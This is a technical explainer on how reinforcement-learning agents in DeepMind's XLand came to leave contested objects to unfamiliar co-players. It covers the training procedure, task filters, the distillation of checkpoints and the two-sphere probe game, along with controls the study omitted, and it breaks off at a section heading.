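# How reinforcement-learning agents come to avoid conflict with co-players they never trained against

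## What counts as avoiding conflict with an unfamiliar co-player

In research on artificial agents that share a world, avoiding conflict means choosing an uncontested way to a goal when a contested one is also open. For example, an agent that needs either of two balls avoids conflict by leaving alone the one another player is after. This behaviour is unremarkable when a programmer writes it in, but more interesting in agents that learned only by collecting reward, and more so if it carries over to players those agents never trained against. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest report of that kind. It describes a DeepMind agent that practised on a vast range of games in a simulated world named XLand and left a contested object alone more often as its training went on.

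### Learning by reward among other players

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), an overview of multi-agent reinforcement learning, describes the process as a loop. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and acts. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the outcome was. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Here the policy is a neural network, so the algorithm adjusts its weights. One run of the loop, from a starting state to an end state or a time limit, is an episode, and the total reward an agent collects in an episode is its return. Training aims for a high return, even if the agent must give up some immediate reward.

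Researchers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses γ = 0.99 in a small foraging task, which makes a reward ten steps later worth about 90% of the same reward now. If the loser of a contest gets nothing, the agent therefore does better to go for an uncontested object ten steps further away than for an equally valuable contested one that it would win less than about 90% of the time.

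With a second player in the world, what happens next depends on both players' actions. From the agent's side, though, the other player's contribution can pass for a property of the world. Write T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) for the probability that state s′ follows state s when the agent does a₁ and the co-player does a₂, and π₂(a₂ | s) for the probability that the co-player's policy picks a₂. The agent then in effect faces a world with this rule of change:

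T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summing over every action a₂.

Suppose a co-player takes the left of two objects in nine episodes out of ten. The agent may learn to go right without representing that anyone else is there, just as it could if a gate blocked the left object equally often.

If the co-player is also learning, π₂ changes over time and so does T₁, so what the agent learned earlier about the gate becomes outdated. Albrecht and colleagues treat this non-stationarity as one of the central difficulties of the field. An unfamiliar co-player poses a related problem, because T₁ changes all at once while the objects and physics stay the same.

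### Conflict, and a way round it

Two players are in conflict when they pursue outcomes that cannot both happen, such as the same object being in two places at once. For example, two drivers turn into a car park with two free spaces, equally near the door, and the first heads for the left one. If the second driver heads for it too, they are in conflict. If she takes the right space when she could still have raced for the left one, she has avoided conflict.

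An agent would be satisfied by either outcome A or outcome B, and its co-player wants C. A and C cannot both happen, but B and C can. The agent avoids conflict if it pursues B while A is still attainable. A driver who finds the left parking space already full has no conflict to avoid. A driver who gives up and goes home stays out of the conflict only by giving up her goal. That is a different case, closer to Chicken, a two-player game in which each player does best by pressing on while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields.

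"Conflict" also has other technical meanings. Albrecht and colleagues list the 78 structurally distinct games with two players, two actions each and strict preferences, and call 21 of them "no-conflict" games because both players like the same outcome best. The car park is free of conflict by that standard, since both drivers like best any arrangement that gives each of them a space. They can still block each other if both try to take the left space.

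Stooke and colleagues measure a game's competitiveness by taking the states in which at least one player earns reward and computing the share in which not all players do. In one of their examples, one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to stand near a yellow pyramid. Both goals can be met at once, but the game's competitiveness is still 2/3, because at least one player earns reward in three combinations of met and unmet goals, and in two of those only one player does. The goals are guaranteed to exclude each other only when the score is 1, which means that no state rewards everyone.

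### Behaviour that resembles avoidance

The most mundane alternative explanation for apparent conflict avoidance is that the agent cannot handle the contested object. An agent that steers badly or drops things will sometimes end up with the other object. This is fairly easy to rule out by testing whether the same agent can fetch the same object when no other player wants it. An agent that handles objects well but ignores its co-player will also sometimes take the uncontested object. In a different XLand game, an earlier version of the agent tended to pick up a sphere at random, and scored nothing when it picked the colour that the co-player's sphere cancelled. When two objects are equally near, an agent choosing at random takes the uncontested one half the time, so evidence of avoidance requires a rate above one half.

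Cooperation on a shared goal can also look like avoidance. In the foraging task of Albrecht and colleagues, two agents on an 11-by-11 grid must collect a light item that one agent can lift and a heavy item that takes both. In the best joint plan, which takes 13 steps, one agent goes straight to the heavy item and waits while its partner picks up the light item and then joins it. The waiting agent leaves the light item to its partner as part of a plan that ends with both lifting the heavy one. In some versions of foraging, every agent earns a point whenever any agent collects something, so an agent loses no reward by leaving an item to a partner. Conflict avoidance doesn't require this common interest, since the two players' goals may be unrelated and the agent may earn nothing from the co-player's success.

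Yielding happens later in an encounter. The agents in *In Trust We Survive* (2026) harvest shared tiles on a grid, and each earns reward only for what it collects itself. Agents with the paper's trust mechanism learned to back off when the environment showed signs of stress, and across 30 runs they clashed over resources substantially less than agents without it. But an agent that backs off may be responding to a conflict already under way, like a driver who starts into the left space, meets another car and reverses out. The paper's measure, conflicts per step, falls both when agents retreat sooner and when they never converge on the same tile, so it can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to record which object the agent headed for before the players were in each other's way.

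Agents may also avoid each other because their designers penalize collisions. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) studies two agents that travel to targets, where a collision ends the episode with a large negative reward. The penalty explains why they keep clear of each other, but the division of roles needs further explanation. Although the layouts were symmetrical, whichever agent found its target first learned to go straight there, and the other learned to give way. Neither could then gain by changing its strategy alone, which makes the arrangement a Nash equilibrium. But each agent learned its role with that particular partner, so two agents that learned to go straight in separate training runs would be expected to collide if their paths crossed, even under the same payoffs.

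### How unfamiliar is the co-player?

That prediction is the reason for testing agents with strangers. From here on, self-play means play between copies of the same policy, in training or in testing, though some authors also use the term when players merely share a learning algorithm. Self-play has produced very strong players of Go and StarCraft. It has a known weakness in cooperative tasks, which *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) attributes to habits that work only when an agent plays with itself.

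Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, exposes such habits. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes the usual method, in which each of several trained agents plays itself and every other agent, and the scores go into a square table. The mean of the diagonal is the self-play score, and the mean of the other entries is the cross-play score. A large gap between the two suggests arbitrary conventions. For example, four agents might learn to pass each other in a corridor, two by keeping left and two by keeping right, with one point for passing and none for a bump. Each passes its own copy every time, so the self-play score is 1. Only four of the twelve mixed pairings match, so the cross-play score is 1/3, which reveals failures that self-play alone would miss. Separate runs may still be too alike if they share the same code, so the paper also pairs agents from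 different implementations of one algorithm.

A held-out co-player is one whose policy the agent never encountered in training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) is a large test suite built on this idea, with more than 50 simulated worlds and over 250 test scenarios. Agents can train in a world without limit, but the "background population" they meet there at test time is new to them. A poor score therefore reflects unfamiliar co-players rather than an unfamiliar world. Agapiou and colleagues warn that without such tests, researchers can mistake agents' overfitting to one another for progress.

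The XLand study took its unfamiliar co-players from the agent's own training run. Stooke and colleagues paired checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's network saved at different points in training. The agent had trained only against agents of earlier generations, never against these copies, so they count as held out under the definition above. Even an identical copy of the agent, as in self-play, counts as held out. But checkpoints from one run descend from the same network and plausibly share many of its tendencies, so success with them is weaker evidence than success with an agent that someone else trained from scratch.

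### What "emergent" claims

In this report, conflict avoidance counts as emergent if no term in the reward encourages it and nobody wrote a training game to produce it. This definition describes what the designers put in, and leaves open what the agent has learned, including whether it represents the other player's wishes or intends to spare that player trouble. The shut-gate example shows how little an agent might need to learn to avoid conflict. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the company's plain-language account of the XLand work, says that intention is hard to pin down in such an environment, but that behaviours that often look accidental still occur consistently.

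The word also doesn't imply that training put no pressure on the agents to behave this way. Reward shaped everything these agents do. Hide and seek was not among the XLand training games, yet the agents improved at it, and Stooke and colleagues point out that training did include games in which a player had to see the other player while that other player pursued a different goal. Agents can learn skills from similar games, so when software generates training games in bulk, they can learn something close to avoidance without anyone designing a game to teach it. Whether the behaviour is useful is a separate question.

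### Judging a reported case

Whether a reported case counts depends first on which co-players the agent trained with, including copies of itself. If the test co-player or a close variant of it was among them, the apparent avoidance may be a convention the agent shares only with its training partners, such as keeping left in a corridor.

Whether an agent's choice counts as avoiding conflict also depends on whether both objects were within reach, equally near and in plain view, and whether the agent could tell what the co-player wanted. In XLand, players see their own goal but not the other's, so an agent has to infer the co-player's goal from the co-player's movements or from expectations it formed in earlier games.

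An agent that seems to avoid conflict may instead be incapable of choosing otherwise, or may have a preference unrelated to the co-player, such as for a colour or for turning right. A comparison could test this by changing only the co-player's goal and keeping the rest of the scene fixed. If the agent still picks the same object, the co-player's goal did not affect its choice.

Whether avoiding conflict benefited the agent depends on the return it would have received by contesting the object. The co-player's return matters too, because an agent that steps aside may leave its own return unchanged and raise the co-player's. Agapiou and colleagues suggest tracking the background players' returns to detect side effects on others.

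The remaining question is whether the behaviour lasts. An agent that learned to step aside among co-players who fought for everything may have no reason to keep doing so among co-players who give way, and further training can remove the behaviour. A single measurement at the end of training is not enough to test this, so the agent must be measured at later checkpoints or after another round of training with different co-players.

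## Training an agent on varied games: the XLand procedure

The XLand agent left contested objects alone, and how surprising that is depends on what it had already encountered in training. Stooke and colleagues describe the training in detail, including the thresholds a practice game had to pass, so readers can work out what kinds of conflict the agent faced and with whom. The procedure dates from 2021, and DeepMind has since changed several parts of it.

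### What a task contains

An XLand task consists of a world, one goal for each player, and the policies that control the co-players. The world defines the terrain, the starting positions of players and objects, and each player's gadget. One gadget freezes an object for five seconds. The other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting position, which makes it effective against rivals. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time.

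Goals combine simple relations among players, objects and coloured floors: being near something, seeing it, holding it or being on it. For example, on(yellow sphere, grey floor) is true while the yellow sphere touches the grey floor. XLand has 212 such relations, and a goal may require any of them to be true or to be false. Relations joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form the goal. If φᵢⱼ is 1 when requirement j of option i holds and 0 when it does not, the reward in state s is

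r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s).

The minimum is 1 only if every requirement in the option holds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option holds. A player therefore earns a reward of 1 at each step when its goal holds, and its return lies between 0 and 900. An agent that gets a sphere onto the right floor at step 200 collects about 700 if the sphere stays there. It collects about half that if a rival keeps the sphere elsewhere for half the remaining time.

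The agent receives a small colour image of what lies in front of it, signals about any object it is holding, its own last action and its own goal. It does not receive the co-player's goal or its own reward, and it has to infer from the image whether its goal is met.

The network's goal attention module handles goals that have several options. It estimates the return the agent would get by pursuing each option alone until the end of the episode, and it shifts the network towards an option whose estimate exceeds the estimate for the whole goal. In one recorded episode, the agent was about to put a black pyramid on an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for another option, placing the pyramid near a yellow sphere, jumped, and the agent did that instead. Nothing in this module refers to other players, but if contested objects had tended to yield less in training, the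 estimate for a contested option would be lower and the agent would turn to another option.

The co-player's behaviour can change the agent's best strategy even when the world and the goals stay the same. Stooke and colleagues imagine two players who each want to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. If the co-player grabs the purple sphere and runs, the agent may do best to ignore it and fetch the yellow one. If the co-player instead uses its gadget to remove the agent on sight, the agent may do best to hide or strike first. The first case is close to conflict avoidance, although the co-player already has the purple sphere when the agent turns away. The space of training tasks included tasks of this general kind, but Stooke and colleagues do not report how many the agent encountered.

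### Measuring how far goals clash

The competitiveness score introduced earlier has a short formula. If N_any is the number of combinations of true and false relations in which at least one player earns reward, and N_all the number in which every player does, then

cooperativeness = N_all / N_any

competitiveness = 1 − N_all / N_any.

Hide and seek has a single relation, whether the seeker sees the hider. The seeker earns reward when it sees the hider, and the hider earns reward when it is not seen, so N_any = 2, N_all = 0 and the competitiveness is 1. If two players both earn reward when the yellow pyramid is near the yellow sphere, N_any and N_all are both 1 and the competitiveness is 0.

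The formula counts each combination once, even if it rarely occurs in play, so a mid-range score is a poor guide to how often two players will get in each other's way. It also leaves out the terrain, even though two players with compatible goals can still collide on a narrow ramp.

When Stooke and colleagues sampled goals at random, they almost never got a fully competitive game, so they wrote a search procedure that edits a game's goals step by step towards a target competitiveness. They used it to spread the games evenly across competitiveness values from 0 to 1. Nobody wrote a training game about stepping aside, but the designers made sure that many candidate games had players with opposed goals.

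### Filtering the practice games

An agent learns nothing from most randomly generated tasks, because it either fails at them completely or has already mastered them. The XLand procedure, called dynamic task generation, tests each candidate task before training on it. The agent and a control policy that picks actions at random each play ten episodes, and the task enters training only if it passes three filters. In the table, R is the agent's return, C is the control policy's return, and the numbers are sample thresholds from Stooke and colleagues.

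| What the filter removes | Condition for keeping the task | Meaning over ten episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are too easy | Pr(R > 450) < 0.1 | The agent never scores above 450 |
| Tasks that are too hard | Pr(R > C + 2) > 0.9 | The agent beats the control policy by more than 2 every time |
| Tasks that random play can solve | mean C < 5 | The control policy averages less than 5 |

If the control policy scores nothing and the agent's ten returns range from 40 to 300, the agent trains on the task. A single return of 500 would exclude the task as too easy, and a single return of 0 as too hard.

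The thresholds were looser at the start of training. The agent had to beat the control policy by 7.5 in at least one episode, and the task counted as too easy only if all ten returns exceeded 375. The starting threshold for the control policy was 0. Returns can't be negative, so requiring an average below 0 would reject every task, and the program presumably accepted an average of exactly zero.

These rules limit which conflicts an agent can practise. Suppose the agent can score only by holding the yellow sphere, and a stronger co-player takes it every time. The agent scores nothing in any trial episode, so the task fails the second filter and the agent never trains on it. Now suppose the agent can also score by holding a purple sphere that the co-player does not need. If the agent still goes for the yellow sphere every time, it scores nothing, and the filter discards a game that could have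 taught it to switch. If it happens to reach the purple sphere in one episode out of ten, the task can pass under the looser thresholds, and training will then reinforce what the agent did in that episode. By this reasoning, the filters let training strengthen a tendency to take uncontested objects only if the agent already shows some of that tendency.

### Populations and generations

No single set of thresholds suits an agent throughout its training, so Stooke and colleagues used population-based training. They trained a group of agents side by side, each with its own thresholds, and let the better settings spread. After an initial period, the program compares the agents every 100 million steps on a separate set of validation tasks. If one agent does at least as well as another on each of three measures, and more than 1% better on their sum, the program can replace the weaker agent with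 a copy of the stronger one. The copy inherits the network weights, thresholds and current training tasks, and the program then changes some of the thresholds at random.

The three measures are percentiles of a normalised score. For each goal, the program divides the agent's return by the best return that any mixture of the known agents can get. Both returns assume the least favourable co-players. The 10th percentile is the score that the agent exceeds on 90% of the goals, so it rises only when the agent improves on goals where it scores poorly. How an agent treats its co-players affects these measures only if it changes the agent's own return.

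Training ran through five generations. The first two used a modified reward, |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|, which rewards the agent each time it achieves or undoes its goal. This pushed the agents to explore. By the end of the second generation they earned at least some reward in 91% of the test tasks, but their 10th-percentile score was only 23%. Generations three to five trained on the ordinary reward, and the final agent reached 95% and 82% on these measures. Most of the tasks on which it scored nothing were impossible for humans too, such as making an unwilling co-player hold an object.

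Each generation after the first began with distillation, which *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as transferring a policy from a teacher network into a newly initialised student. The teacher was the best agent of the previous generation. Starting a new student from a teacher worked better than training the same agent for longer. Stooke and colleagues kept training the fourth generation for comparison, and the fifth overtook it with the same amount of training.

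DeepMind reports that each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. At the reported speed of roughly 50,000 steps a second, that is about 46 days of continuous play.

### How the practice games changed

From the third generation on, the co-players in the tasks that passed the filters became stronger on average, the games became more competitive, and the goals had fewer options. More relations also had to change from their starting values before the agent could earn any reward. The filters produced these trends without anyone programming them, because as an agent improved, easy tasks began to fail the first filter and harder ones began to pass the second. The data come from one agent per population, so they do not show how much the trends varied between agents.

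The co-players grew stronger for two reasons. Each new generation added a stronger agent to the pool of possible co-players, which would raise the average strength even without the filters. The pool did not change within a generation, so any rise during one must come from the filters.

Of these trends, only the increase in co-players' strength clearly supports the idea that the agent learned avoidance by meeting tougher rivals more often, because a stronger rival makes a contest harder to win. The decline in options counts against this explanation, since an agent whose goal has a single option has no second object to turn to. Rising competitiveness is ambiguous because it means more opposed goals but also a smaller share of outcomes that reward both players, with none at a competitiveness of 1. The most useful number would be the share of tasks in which a capable co-player wanted one object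 and the agent had another that would do. Stooke and colleagues report a separate average for each property, and this share cannot be calculated from those averages.

### What the ablations measured

Stooke and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed parts of the method and measured how much the 10th-percentile score fell. The setup was similar to the third generation's, with 20 billion steps of training. Replacing population-based training with a fixed set of eight agents lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Also removing goal attention lowered it by about another 30%. Removing dynamic task generation lowered the score by about 65%.

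The starting point for that last figure is somewhat unclear. The paper says the other aspects of the method were kept constant, which could mean the full method or the version already without the other two components. Either way, the choice of practice tasks mattered more than anything else that was removed. In a separate test of early training, an agent trained with the full method earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, while an agent trained with neither task filtering nor the exploration reward learned no meaningful policy.

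But these experiments measured agents' scores, not whether they left contested objects alone. An agent trained without the filters might avoid conflict less because it never met strong rivals at the right moment, or because it was worse at everything. To separate these explanations, researchers would also have to run the avoidance test on agents trained without the filters.

Later work supports selecting tasks by difficulty, but found a better method than these filters. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, DeepMind's successor to the XLand agent, which trained in an extended XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. An expanded version of the old filters clearly beat uniform sampling, but prioritised level replay did better still. This method draws training tasks from an archive of those with high estimated regret, which is the gap between the return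 the agent got and the return it could have got. AdA also trained without the earlier agent's population-based training and exploration reward.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes MAESTRO, a method that measures regret for each pairing of an environment with a co-player. The pairing matters because, in one of the thesis's examples, the environment with the highest average regret and the co-player with the highest average regret were not the pair with the highest regret. The XLand filters also judged each task together with its co-players, but used fixed tests of difficulty rather than regret.

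These successors don't repeat the conditions under which the XLand agent came to avoid conflict. AdA's multi-agent training mixed single-player tasks with fully cooperative ones, in which both players had the same goal and competitiveness was therefore 0. XLand-MiniGrid, a fast two-dimensional relative of XLand that researchers still use, differs even more from the original. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its tasks as a goal plus a set of rules for how objects change, with no co-player in the definition and an agent that isn't told its goal.

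### Whom the agent had met

In every generation, the agents trained with other players, many of which had opposing goals. The pool of co-players began with two policies, one that never moves and one that acts at random. The best agent from each generation then joined the pool, so by the fifth generation it held six policies.

The pool never included the co-players used in the later probe games. Those co-players were 13 checkpoints of the fifth generation itself, saved 10 billion steps apart.

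Stooke and colleagues state explicitly that the fifth-generation agent's co-players in training came only from previous generations. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, instead describes the agents of a population as occasional opponents and partners of one another during training. If that were right, the fifth-generation agent would have practised with close contemporaries, some of which might have shared its weights after a copying step, and the checkpoints would hardly count as held out. The statement by Stooke and colleagues is stronger evidence because they ran the training.

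Stooke and colleagues argue that even six co-player policies could expose the agent to an enormous range of behaviour over its 200 billion steps of experience, because the co-players received many different goals. The same network might chase a cube in one game and hide from the agent in the next. This argument is good for variety in goals but weaker for variety in how co-players pursue them. A network that always gives up an object after one failed grab may do so whatever its goal, and an agent can learn to exploit that habit.

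The pool of co-players also included agents from the first two generations, which had been rewarded for achieving a goal and then undoing it. These agents may have seized objects and soon let them go, which would make waiting or fighting for an object more worthwhile than against a player that kept it. If so, the final agent could have learned much about stubborn competition only from the agents of generations three and four.

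### How closely the checkpoints resemble their teacher

The best fourth-generation agent was both a co-player for the fifth-generation agents and the teacher they learned from by distillation. If a fifth-generation checkpoint still behaves much like its teacher, an agent that meets it in a test is playing with a near copy of an old training partner.

During distillation, the student plays and the program compares the two networks' action probabilities at each step. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

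ℓₜ = (1 − rₜ₋₁) · KL(teacher ‖ student).

The KL divergence is 0 when the student gives every action the same probability as the teacher, and grows as their probabilities diverge. The factor in front sets the loss to 0 whenever the agent earned reward at the previous step. The student therefore copies how its teacher pursues a goal, but not what the teacher does once the goal is satisfied. Copying the pursuit matters for conflict avoidance because an agent normally chooses between two objects before it has earned any reward, so a habit of going for one kind of object could pass from teacher to student.

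*Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) gives reason to expect that an XLand student would copy its teacher closely at first. In that paper, students that generated their own experience, as XLand students did, came to match the teacher's behaviour well in the situations they encountered. On average, they also recovered the teacher's performance in only a third as many steps as students that learned from situations the teacher had generated. Unlike those students, which only had to imitate, the XLand students also pursued reward, which could pull them away from the teacher wherever the teacher played badly.

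The distillation loss also applied only to the first 4 billion steps of a generation. The first checkpoint comes 10 billion steps into the generation and the last comes at 130 billion, so they had trained without a teacher for 6 billion and 126 billion steps respectively. Early checkpoints should therefore resemble the fourth-generation agent more than late ones do, which makes them less convincing as unfamiliar co-players.

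By the end of training, the fourth- and fifth-generation agents behaved visibly differently. As the hider in hide and seek, the fourth-generation agent moved somewhat randomly, with abrupt turns, while the fifth-generation agent moved away from the seeker and often put a ramp between them. In capture the flag, the older agent often failed to find its way back to base, and the newer one usually succeeded. Similarly, in AdA's training, a student distilled from a partly trained teacher ended up scoring well above a teacher of the same size, even when their total experience was equal. A student may still share its teacher's habits where the teacher already played well. For instance, the fourth- and fifth-generation agents both held the top of a hill by pushing the other player away.

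Stooke and colleagues do not report a direct comparison, which would be simple to make by showing the fourth-generation agent and each checkpoint the same scenes and measuring how often they choose differently. They did have less closely related players available. Five of the seven co-players in their main test set were agents trained earlier in the project on simpler versions of the tasks, and the fifth generation had never trained with any of those five. But for the probe games on social behaviour, including the one on avoiding conflict, they paired the checkpoints with one another.

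## Testing for avoidance: the two-sphere game and its controls

To test for conflict avoidance, Stooke and colleagues wrote a probe game, a game that exists only to reveal one behaviour and never appears in training. They expected agents to avoid conflict more as training went on, provided they had another way to earn reward. The game has two players, a purple sphere and a yellow sphere. One of them, here called the flexible player, earns reward while either sphere is on the orange floor. Its co-player earns reward only while the yellow sphere is on the grey floor:

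flexible player: on(purple sphere, orange floor) or on(yellow sphere, orange floor)

co-player: on(yellow sphere, grey floor)

If the flexible player uses the purple sphere, both players can earn reward until the episode ends. If it uses the yellow one, the co-player earns nothing while that sphere is on the orange floor. The co-player has no alternative, so the test measures only the flexible player's choice.

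Neither player sees the other's goal, so the flexible player can find out which sphere its co-player wants only by watching where the co-player goes. If it commits to a sphere before the co-player's movement reveals that goal, its choice reflects a habit rather than a response to this particular co-player.

### The layout of the world

Stooke and colleagues wanted the two spheres to differ only in whether the co-player needed them. Both players start equally far from both spheres, and both spheres are equally far from a target floor, so the trip should take the same time with either. Even a small difference in travel time would matter. The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so a delay of ten steps, or about 1.3 seconds, would reduce the discounted value by about 10%. If the purple sphere were ten steps closer, an agent that ignored its co-player would still have good reason to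 prefer it.

Both players can see the target floors from the start. If the orange floor were out of sight, the flexible player would have to search for it and might use whichever sphere was nearby when it found the floor.

The number of worlds is less clear. According to the paper's main text, which introduces three probe games together, each pair of players met in 1,000 different worlds. The appendix, which describes the games separately, lists 1,000 worlds for hide and seek and for a game modelled on Chicken, but a single world and 1,000 episodes for the two-sphere game. The appendix is probably right because it is more specific.

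Using a single world lets the test place two spheres at equal distances, which a randomly generated world would rarely do. But an XLand world also fixes where every object and player starts, so the uncontested sphere was purple and in the same place in every episode.

### How competitive the game is

The competitiveness formula, one minus the share of rewarding combinations that reward every player, gives two different answers for this game. The goals involve three relations: purple on orange, yellow on orange and yellow on grey. If each can hold independently of the others, there are eight combinations. Seven reward at least one player and three reward both, so the competitiveness is 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, or about 0.57.

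But two of those three combinations have the yellow sphere on the orange floor and the grey floor at once. Being on a floor means touching it, so a sphere could be on both only where the two floors meet. If they don't meet, five rewarding combinations remain:

| Purple sphere on orange floor? | Yellow sphere | Who earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | On neither floor | Flexible player |
| No | On orange floor | Flexible player |
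| Yes | On orange floor | Flexible player |
| No | On grey floor | Co-player |
| Yes | On grey floor | Both |

Only one of the five combinations rewards both players, so the competitiveness is 1 − 1/5 = 4/5. This figure is the better one if the floors are apart, because the formal definition counts only combinations that can occur in the simulation.

Without the purple option, only the yellow sphere would matter and the competitiveness would be 1. Adding the purple option lowers competitiveness only to 4/5, even though it lets both players earn reward for most of an episode. A high score therefore doesn't mean that conflict is hard to avoid, and filtering games by competitiveness would not pick out those where an agent could learn to avoid conflict.

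### The matchups and the curve

The players were the 13 fifth-generation checkpoints. Because the two roles differ, each checkpoint played both roles with every checkpoint, including itself, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 matchups. Each matchup ran for 1,000 episodes, for a total of 169,000 episodes, or about 152 million steps per player. This is roughly a thousandth of the agent's training.

Stooke and colleagues found that avoidance rose with training. When checkpoints played with copies of themselves, later ones left the yellow sphere to their co-player more often than earlier ones did, although this did not raise their returns on average. The paper shows the result as a shaded grid and two curves, but its text gives no figure for the size of the increase.

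The self-play curve alone cannot show which player changed. Both players in a later matchup have trained for longer, so the co-player may have become quicker at fetching the yellow sphere, leaving the flexible player with the purple one. In the second curve, an early checkpoint played the flexible role with increasingly trained co-players and did not avoid conflict. More capable co-players were therefore not enough to make an early agent use the purple sphere, so at least part of the change must be in the flexible player.

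The rest of the grid could help show whether late checkpoints choose purple in response to their co-players. If a late checkpoint chooses purple more often with co-players that go straight to the yellow sphere, it is probably responding to them. If it chooses purple equally often with every co-player, its choice may have nothing to do with the co-player. Stooke and colleagues do not discuss this comparison.

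They also don't explain how they decided which sphere an agent had chosen. They could have recorded the first sphere it approached, the first it picked up or the one it put on the orange floor. Suppose one agent goes directly to the purple sphere in 70 episodes out of 100. Another always goes for the yellow sphere first, but loses it in 70 episodes and then fetches the purple one. If the sphere on the orange floor counts as the choice, both agents avoid conflict 70% of the time. If the first sphere approached counts instead, the second agent never avoids conflict, which is correct under the definition used here because it turned to the purple sphere only after losing the yellow one.

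Episodes in which the flexible player moves neither sphere pose a similar problem. If these count as failures to avoid conflict, an agent can appear to become more avoidant just by getting better at carrying spheres. This is probably a minor concern, because even the first checkpoint had 10 billion steps of training and began as a student of a capable teacher. Reporting separate shares for episodes in which the player moves the purple sphere, the yellow sphere or neither would distinguish avoidance from improved carrying.

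### What a thousand episodes can establish

If an agent chooses the purple sphere with probability p, the standard error of the share observed in n independent episodes is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is largest when p = 0.5, where n = 1,000 gives √(0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.016, or about 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two matchups has a standard error of at most 2.2 points, so a gap of 5 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Random variation between episodes is therefore unlikely to explain a steady rise over 13 checkpoints.

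But this precision applies only to the one world tested. All 1,000 episodes start from the same positions and differ mainly because the agents pick their actions at random from the probabilities their networks produce. Suppose an agent would choose purple 90% of the time in half of all suitable worlds and 30% in the other half. Its average is 60%, but a test in any one world would give a result close to 90% or 30%, with a small standard error either way. Running one episode in each of 1,000 worlds would estimate the 60% average with a standard error of about 1.5 points. That design uses the same number of episodes, and Stooke and colleagues used it for their other two multiplayer probe games. The difficulty would be building 1,000 worlds with equal distances.

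The 13 checkpoints also all come from one agent, so they show how that agent changed during training but not how much separately trained agents differ. Such differences can be large. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. They then offered each agent a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

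Those maze agents had to choose between objects they had never been rewarded for reaching, whereas both spheres are part of the XLand agent's goal. XLand training was also far more varied, which may make arbitrary preferences less likely. Even so, the maze result is a good reason not to treat one training history as typical.

### Other explanations for the curve

Stooke and colleagues argue that, with the distances equal, an agent has no reason to choose the uncontested sphere except to avoid conflict. That holds for an agent that chooses only by expected reward. A trained network may also have preferences that make no difference to its reward, or respond to something that usually accompanies conflict. Several such explanations predict the same curve, and each suggests a control:

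| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers purple | Swap the colours, so that the co-player needs the purple sphere | It still chooses purple |
| The agent prefers one side | Use a mirror image of the world | It still goes to the same side |
| The agent leaves moving objects alone | Use an idle co-player and set the yellow sphere rolling | It chooses purple more often than when both spheres are still |
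| The agent keeps away from the other player | Give the co-player an unrelated goal that takes it past the yellow sphere | It chooses purple as often as before |
| The result is peculiar to one training run | Repeat the training with other random seeds | Other runs show no rise, or a fall |

Stooke and colleagues report none of these controls for the two-sphere game. All but the repeated training runs would have taken little compute. For example, repeating only the 13 matchups between identical checkpoints takes 13,000 episodes, or fewer than 12 million steps per player. In another part of the study, they trained the agent on new tasks for 100 million steps in about half an hour.

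#### A preference for purple

XLand's training procedure makes a strong preference for purple unlikely. Its game generator picked objects at random and recoloured them, so no colour should have been more rewarding than another overall. But when two spheres are equally good, even a slight colour preference can decide the choice, and reward would do little to correct it. Such a preference could also drift during training and produce a rising curve. If it were equally likely to drift towards either colour, a single run would have a 1 in 2 chance of drifting towards the uncontested sphere, and five independent runs would have a 1 in 32 chance of all doing so.

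Swapping the colours tests this on the existing checkpoints, without any new training. The quantity to measure is

effect = P(purple | co-player needs yellow) − P(purple | co-player needs purple).

Suppose an agent chooses purple 80% of the time in the original game and 60% of the time after the swap. Judging by the original game alone, we would think it avoids conflict 80% of the time. But after the swap, it chooses the uncontested sphere, now yellow, only 40% of the time, so it averages 60% over both games. The co-player's need shifts its choice by 20 points, and the rest of the apparent avoidance comes from a preference for purple. An agent that had a fixed preference and ignored its co-player would have an effect of zero, however often it chose purple.

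An idle co-player also gives a useful baseline: how often the agent uses the purple sphere when nobody competes for the yellow one. If that is already 70% of the time, then 75% with an active co-player is weak evidence of avoidance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured something similar by putting an invisible object in the maze. Their agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the yellow line, so they counted picking an object first in 80% of episodes as a full preference. Idle co-players were available, since Stooke and colleagues used them when they changed an agent's goal mid-episode.

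#### A habit of leaving moving objects alone

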